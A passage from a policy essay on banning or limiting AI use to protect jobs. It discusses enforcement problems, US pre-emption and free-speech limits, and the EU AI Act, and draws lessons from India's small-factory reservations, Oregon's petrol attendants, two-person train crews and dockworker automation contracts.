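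Companies also have reasons to misstate AI's role in job cuts. An executive who wants to impress investors may credit AI for cuts that had other causes, while a personnel department has good reason to leave the AI box on a state form blank. Oracle reported in its annual filing that its workforce had fallen by about 21,000, and stated separately that AI "has resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce", but it didn't say how many of those jobs were cut because of AI.

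Senator Michelle Hinchey, who sponsored the New York bill, originally included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. She dropped it because it was unclear where the money would go. Removing the tax probably also made employers' reports more honest, since taxing them for each displaced worker would give them a reason to report fewer.

Enforcing a rule that punishes replacement would therefore require evidence that doesn't depend on the employer's explanation. Payroll records show how many agents the insurer employs, and phone records show how many calls software handles. Comparing many insurers that adopted AI with many that didn't could estimate AI's average effect on employment reasonably well. That would help a legislature decide whether to extend a ban, but it couldn't prove why one insurer cut 60 jobs.

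### Models and workers outside the system

The insurer could avoid its developer's monitoring by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. No outside company would receive its requests, and whoever released the model couldn't take it back. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new suppliers can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established companies may push customers towards less scrupulous suppliers.

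This gap is smaller than it looks for a large insurer, which still has an address, a licence to lose, claims files to inspect and employees who may report it. Open-weight models would cause more trouble at a five-person firm that no regulator visits. A sector-limited rule therefore fails against open-weight models if it relies mainly on developers, but is merely harder to enforce if it relies on users.

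The insurer might also send its claims to a contractor abroad that decides them with AI. A state could hold the insurer responsible for whatever its contractors do, because the insurer needs a licence to sell policies there. Exporters would still lose business to foreign rivals that use AI. Gyges, in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, compares such exporters to American carmakers with strong job protections, which lost ground to more automated Japanese factories. The comparison suits software or manufacturing much better than health insurance, where customers can't easily buy from an unlicensed foreign company.

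An examiner might also photograph a file and ask the chatbot about it on her own phone. This would leave no trace in the insurer's logs, and the developer would see only a personal account with no link to the insurer. Searching employees' phones would be far out of proportion to the problem. A sensible rule would require the insurer to forbid private use, train its staff and investigate examiners whose output suddenly doubled. Secret use may lead to bad decisions and leaked medical records, but it is less of a threat to jobs, because an insurer can't openly plan to dismiss half its examiners by relying on a tool it has banned.

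### What American law would allow

Whether state limits on AI use survive depends partly on Congress, which can override state law (a power called pre-emption). As of late November 2026, it had passed no statute doing so for AI. On 1 July 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote was 99 to 1, according to Addicting Info, and *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the decision a clear rejection.

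President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive order can't void a state statute by itself. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the Colorado act in court, but the state replaced it in May before any judge ruled.

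Several bills would settle the matter. A June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill, would leave most limits on AI use in place. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, provided they imposed no duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release.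 A state could therefore forbid the insurer to decide claims with AI. But it probably could not pause frontier training by requiring a licence, because the bill defines auditing to include any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers get approval before training.

That may change when Democrats take control of the House in January. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. A ban on AI claims decisions protects examiners' jobs, but it may not protect patients if examiners make more mistakes than the AI.

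Free speech is the other constraint. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws were so broad that they could deter parody and satire, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. They also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court held that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The case complicates permitted-use lists because the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing while allowing it for health research.

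Deciding whether to pay a claim is conduct more than speech, so a ban on AI claims decisions should be fairly safe from a free-speech challenge. Answering customers' questions by phone is closer to speech. A national list that allowed only science and medicine would be the most vulnerable, because it would also stop novelists, newspapers and film studios from using AI to write or edit. In November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required AI services to warn users that answers might be wrong, objecting that it would cover artistic work and might be unconstitutional (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A ban on the use itself would raise that concern more sharply than a required warning.

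### The European Union's list

The EU has a prohibited-use list in force, but it has little to do with jobs. The AI Act bans practices including social scoring, most police use of real-time biometric identification in public, and emotion detection in workplaces and schools. Gyges notes that the Act restricts but does not ban AI in hiring, credit scoring, education and medical devices.

In Europe the insurer's call centre therefore generally couldn't use AI to read its agents' emotions, but the Act would let it replace them all with AI. The Act's list of prohibited practices aims to protect people's rights, and most of its bans apply in any industry and to models of any size, which avoids the problems of industry codes and compute thresholds. An inspector who finds emotion-detection software in an office doesn't need to know how the employer uses its other AI. Enforcement is harder in the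 American example because the same software is lawful in one department and unlawful in another.

### Exemptions, lobbying and expiry dates

Even a strict ban on AI phone calls would need exceptions. Deaf customers may rely on software that turns speech into text, and during an epidemic the insurer might get more calls than people could answer. An exemption for small firms would be popular, but if the cut-off were 50 employees, as in New York's reporting bill, the insurer could avoid the ban by hiring a 40-person contractor that uses AI to handle the calls.

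Lobbyists would fight over each exemption. According to PYMNTS's account of a UC Berkeley Labor Center analysis, unions, civil-society groups and professional associations increasingly agree that AI shouldn't take over essential human work. Dozens of states are considering rules that keep a person involved, most often for nurses, social workers, benefits caseworkers and insurance claims staff. Technology companies lobby just as hard for federal pre-emption and for bills that authorise automated services. Call-centre agents are less likely to have a professional association, so the insurer's examiners might win protection while its agents got none, even if the agents would find it harder to get other work.

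Professions protected by a ban on AI will rarely say that it should end. An expiry date helps because it makes them argue their case again with newer evidence. If the ban lapses unless the legislature renews it, supporters must win another vote, whereas a ban that only requires a review can continue if legislators do nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports bans that end on a set date, but a fixed date also gives insurers a reason to buy AI software early and lobby for the ban to lapse.

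The FRONTIER Act has unusually strict expiry rules. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its deployment, and could limit the restriction to "particular purposes or uses". A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Ninety days would be far too short for a rule about claims examiners, since an insurer can't reorganise a department every three months. Requiring a new finding every three to five years, based on data on claims errors, appeals and employment, would be more reasonable.

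### How many companies to watch

Enforcing a compute-based pause would mean inspecting far fewer places than enforcing limits on use. Curl and Rozenshtein report that one company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use, that TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and that Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the cloud computing that developers use. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that there are five to ten American frontier developers. But a lasting pause would also have to cover foreign developers, hidden chips and thousands of researchers.

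A permitted-use list would apply to nearly every business. The United States has about six million companies with employees. Inspecting 1 percent of them a year would require 1,200 inspectors making 50 visits each, and the average company would be inspected once a century. So enforcement would depend on complaints, whistleblowers and developers' reports.

A ban on one use in one industry is much easier to enforce. State insurance departments already license and examine insurers, so they could check for banned uses of AI during those examinations. Licensing boards can do the same for therapists.

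Cheating also undermines a pause more than it undermines limits on use. If an insurer secretly uses AI to decide claims, it harms its own patients and staff, and the state can fine it when the evidence turns up. But a single developer that secretly breaks a pause may build the model the pause was meant to prevent, and a fine the following year would be of little use.

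## What earlier limits on labour-saving technology did

Governments and unions restricted labour-saving technology long before AI. India reserved hundreds of products for small factories, and Oregon and New Jersey barred drivers from pumping their own petrol. American regulators require two people on most freight trains, and a union contract keeps fully automated equipment out of ports from Maine to Texas. The evidence is best for India, where the rule was meant to create jobs but seems to have held employment back.

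### India's small factories

In 1967 India's government began reserving certain manufactured goods for small producers. The list started with 47 products and had passed 1,000 by 1996. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) reports that the only criterion official documents gave for choosing products was whether small firms could make them.

The rule limited machinery by defining small firms according to what their plant and machinery had cost. From 1999 the limit was 10 million rupees, a little over $200,000 at the time. A firm that grew past the limit could keep making a reserved product only if it froze its output or exported most of it. Supporters expected small, labour-intensive factories to employ India's surplus workers.

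The government started taking products off the list in large numbers in 1997 and removed the last ones in 2015. Because products lost protection in different years, Martin and colleagues could compare factories before and after the change with factories it hadn't yet reached. They used a survey of about 30,000 factories a year from 2000 to 2007 and estimated

log yᵢₜ = βDᵢₜ + αᵢ + αₜ + ωᵢₜ

y is a factory's employment, output or average wage, and D switches from 0 to 1 when the factory's product comes off the list. αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between factories, αₜ for whatever affected all factories in a given year, and ω is the remaining error. β is the approximate proportional change in y that came with losing protection.

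Factories that started making a product after it came off the list of reserved goods increased employment by 7.7 percent, output by 26 percent and average wages by 7 percent. Small factories that were already making the product cut both employment and output by nearly 6 percent. The median small factory making reserved goods had 23 workers, so an employment cut of that size meant losing little more than one job.

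To find the net effect, Martin and colleagues compared 339 districts by the share of their factory jobs that had been in products that lost protection. The average share, 7.6 percent, was associated with 6 percent more factory employment, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 percent. They found no sign that the reform had pushed workers into informal workshops, which pay less.

Some of the gain may have come at the expense of neighbouring districts. Employment appeared to grow more slowly where the surrounding districts lost more protection, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. If it were correct, the average gain would fall to about 2.5 percent. Either way, the results do not support the idea that the reservations had raised total employment.

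The government also didn't choose at random which products to release first, and its advisers considered recent innovation. Martin and colleagues checked for unusual growth before each release and found none. The study follows factories and districts, not people, so it can't show whether a brickmaker who lost a job at a small kiln got one at a larger kiln. This is a more important gap for anyone worried about workers. The study also doesn't measure prices.

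India's rule is a poor guide to a ban on replacing people with AI, because large factories also hire people, but a better guide to exemptions for small firms. Once the limit no longer applied, factories just below it, with 9 to 10 million rupees of machinery, increased their investment most. They had apparently been staying small so they could keep making their product. A law that let only firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI could also lead firms to stay small.

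### Petrol attendants in Oregon

Oregon's legislators were worried about fires and attendants' jobs when they banned self-service petrol in 1951, according to OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023). Governor Tina Kotek ended the ban in August 2023. That left New Jersey as the only state with such a ban, Fortune (2023) reported.

The best evidence on prices comes from 2018, when Oregon let stations in counties of 40,000 or fewer people offer self-service. Using daily prices at stations across the state from 2016 to 2019, the economist Vitor Melo found that prices in the affected counties fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, saving a household with three drivers about $90 a year, according to Reason's *Study*. A 2023 brief based on this work from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts a larger saving in cities and in New Jersey, where labour costs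 more.

If a station sold 100,000 gallons a month, the ban would have cost its customers $4,400 a month at 4.4 cents a gallon. That is less than the full-time pay of two attendants at $15 an hour.

A spokeswoman for the motorists' association AAA said research showed that the ban was not a significant factor in the price of petrol, according to East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023). The disagreement with Melo may be small, since 4.4 cents is only about 1 percent of a $4 gallon and is easy to miss among ordinary price swings. Melo's estimate also comes entirely from rural counties, so anything else that lowered rural prices relative to city prices after 2018 would distort it. It covers only prices, so it doesn't show how many attendants' jobs the ban had saved.

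The data behind the safety argument are weak. American petrol stations have more than 4,000 fires a year, which together kill an average of three people and injure 43. But OPB notes that nearly half of these fires don't involve vehicles, and that the figures for fires at the pump don't separate human error from mechanical failure. Comparing fire rates in states with and without self-service would be a better test.

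By 2023 the argument about jobs had weakened too, because some owners were struggling to find attendants. Brennan, a legislative analyst, lists this difficulty among the issues lawmakers discussed in committee.

Oregon kept some protection, however. The new law requires stations that offer self-service to have at least one person available to serve drivers and to charge the same price either way, according to the Oregon Legislature's summary. AAA supported the price rule so that elderly and disabled drivers wouldn't have to pay more. A similar law for AI could let a call centre use chatbots as long as any customer could reach a person at no extra charge. Such a law would save fewer jobs than a ban but cost much less.

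### The second person on the train

American railroads cut their crews from about five people per train in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, as technology took over more of the work. The federal government set no minimum crew size until 2024, after some railroads had begun running trains with only one person. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one in the Eleventh Circuit case *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), which sets out the evidence on both sides.

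The rule requires two crew members by default. A large railroad may use one if it convinces the Federal Railroad Administration that this would be "as safe or safer". Smaller railroads can usually notify the agency and adopt some safety measures, unless they want to start carrying hazardous materials with one crew member. The Illinois law on AI therapy has no such exception.

Regulators had taken up the issue after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people. The agency argues that a second person can catch mistakes, apply hand brakes and take over some duties if the driver falls ill. It lists eight safety functions that a conductor performs and automatic train control doesn't. One former driver testified that a conductor had saved a child on the track by running onto the front of the engine to wave a warning.

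These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't show how many accidents the rule prevents. The agency also cites a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. Most trains had at least two crew members throughout that period, so the rise is hardly evidence that one is too few. In 2019 the agency dropped an earlier proposal because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. Another court threw out that decision, partly because the agency had ignored safety concerns. The National Taxpayers Union says in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely.

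Nobody has yet measured how the two-person rail crew rule affects jobs or freight prices. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. Railroads objected that this left out the wages they could have saved with smaller crews. The court's majority replied that the railroads hadn't shown those savings to be large, since the rule lets them apply for an exception. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports that the dissenting judge thought the agency had not adequately considered the cost or explained its change of position.

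The dispute over cost is also about jobs, because both depend on how easily railroads can get exceptions. If exceptions are easy to get, the rule will cost little but save few conductors' jobs. If they are "virtually impossible" to get, as the railroads say, it could save many jobs and cost far more than $6.6 million.

Even with a rule that protects the second crew member on a train, conductors could lose work if freight moves to driverless trucks. The railroads' trade association submitted a study warning that automation may give trucks a labour-cost advantage.

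### Cranes from Maine to Texas

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won limits on automation by bargaining. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, signed a six-year agreement with the employers' group USMX after a three-day strike in October 2024. USMX's *Master Contract* runs until September 2030 and raises the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour.

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the longshore contract bars employers from installing equipment "devoid of human interaction" and has an arbitrator decide when the union and employers can't agree on new technology. According to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, each crane that stacks containers in the yard must have one union worker, who may operate it remotely. Rules that require only human sign-off don't set a fixed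 ratio of workers to machines. The contract also bars employers from using remote control for the cranes that load and unload ships, or AI for clerical work.

The previous contract had also prohibited full automation, S&P Global (2023) reported. The new one gives ports more leeway to introduce technology but requires them to hire workers when they do, according to Fortune (2025).

It is hard to tell how much automation these contracts have prevented. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found automated cargo-handling equipment at four of the ten largest American container ports and at nine of ten foreign ports. Labour agreements were one reason for the difference, but the foreign ports also handled more cargo. One person in the industry estimated that a terminal needs 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year for automation to pay off, and most American ports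 handle less. GAO found too few studies of automation's effects to draw broad conclusions.

The west coast, where a different union bargains, allows a rough comparison. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study for that union concluded that automating two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 600. Employers point to a terminal where volume nearly doubled after it installed modern yard cranes, and hours worked rose equally, but USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) doesn't give the hours the same cargo would have taken with the old cranes. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* suggests that growth or decline in trade may affect port jobs more than automation does.

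The evidence from ports suggests that automation improves safety. One operator told GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month before it adopted automated yard cranes and none in the months since. This is one terminal over a short period, but keeping people away from heavy equipment should make them safer. Automation's effect on speed is less clear. Some operators said automated equipment moved containers more slowly, so the contract may cost shippers less than its critics assume.

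### Who gained, and for how long

These rules most helped people who already had the job or the business. India's rules protected small producers from large competitors but hurt the workers those competitors would have hired. New dockworkers start at $27 to $30 an hour and need four years of sufficient service to reach the top rate.

The costs of these limits were spread more thinly than the benefits. By Melo's estimate, self-service saves each driver about $30 a year, which is too little for most people to lobby over, whereas an attendant could lose a whole income. This helps to explain why Oregon's ban lasted 72 years and India's reservations 48. Once India began removing products in earnest, it took another 18 years to finish. It left some of the most widely made products until late, including a type of brick that nearly 4,500 factories were producing when it came off the list in 2007.

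Neither rule had an expiry date. The port contract does, but dockworkers can strike for a new one when it ends. (Long-lived rules are also the ones that economists get round to studying, so these cases probably make restrictions look more durable than they usually are.)

Companies mostly adapted to the rules without breaking them. Indian factories stayed under the machinery limit, and ports bought cranes that still needed an operator. In both cases, what companies did depended on the exact wording of the rules, which would matter at least as much for AI.

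### What displaced workers lose

None of this research followed the people who lost their jobs. Studies that follow them give defenders of job protection better evidence. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, tracked experienced workers in Pennsylvania who had left struggling firms. Their long-term losses averaged 25 percent of earnings a year, and were substantial even for those who found new jobs at similar firms. The figure may be too high for workers whom AI replaces in a healthy economy, because many of the Pennsylvania workers lost their jobs during a deep industrial slump.

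The closest precedent for call centres is the telephone exchange. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that switched at different times. Women who came of age after the change were as likely to have jobs as those before them, because secretarial and service work grew. But the operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

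This supports either slowing automation or compensating the people it replaces, and compensation may be much cheaper. Suppose a call-centre agent earns $40,000 a year and AI could do her work for a fifth of that. A ban would cost the company $32,000 a year. If she would otherwise find a job that pays 25 percent less, making up the difference would cost $10,000 a year. But compensation would cost more than the ban if she couldn't find another job, and she would get no help if the legislature rejected the ban and never approved the payments.

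### Where the comparison with AI fails

Each of these rules covered something an inspector could see, such as a petrol pump, a crane, the people on a train or the machinery in a factory. An insurer could use the same general-purpose model for permitted and forbidden tasks, with no visible difference between them.

Workers in the historical cases could also move to jobs that the new machine couldn't do. A petrol pump can't run a shop till, and a telephone switch couldn't type letters, but a general-purpose model may also take the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. The good results for young women after 1920 depended on the growth of office jobs, which are now among the most exposed to AI.

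AI is also changing much faster. Railroads took about thirty years to go from five people per train to two, which gave unions plenty of time to negotiate. A six-year contract on AI signed in late 2020 would have come two years before ChatGPT. The dockworkers' ban on AI in clerical work runs until 2030, by which time the software may be able to do far more of that work at a much lower price. The cost of Oregon's ban, by contrast, probably changed little from year to year, because a self-service pump always saved about the same amount of labour. A ban on using AI becomes more expensive as AI improves, so Oregon's 4.4 cents a gallon is a poor guide to its cost.

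No one limited pumps or cranes for fear that a more advanced model might escape human control. Their relevance to that danger depends on whether restricting a technology's customers in one place slows its development elsewhere, and the evidence from ports gives little reason to think it does. A terminal in Rotterdam began automating in the early 1990s. By 2023, six of the ten foreign ports that GAO examined had remotely operated cranes for loading ships, while none of the ten largest American ports did.
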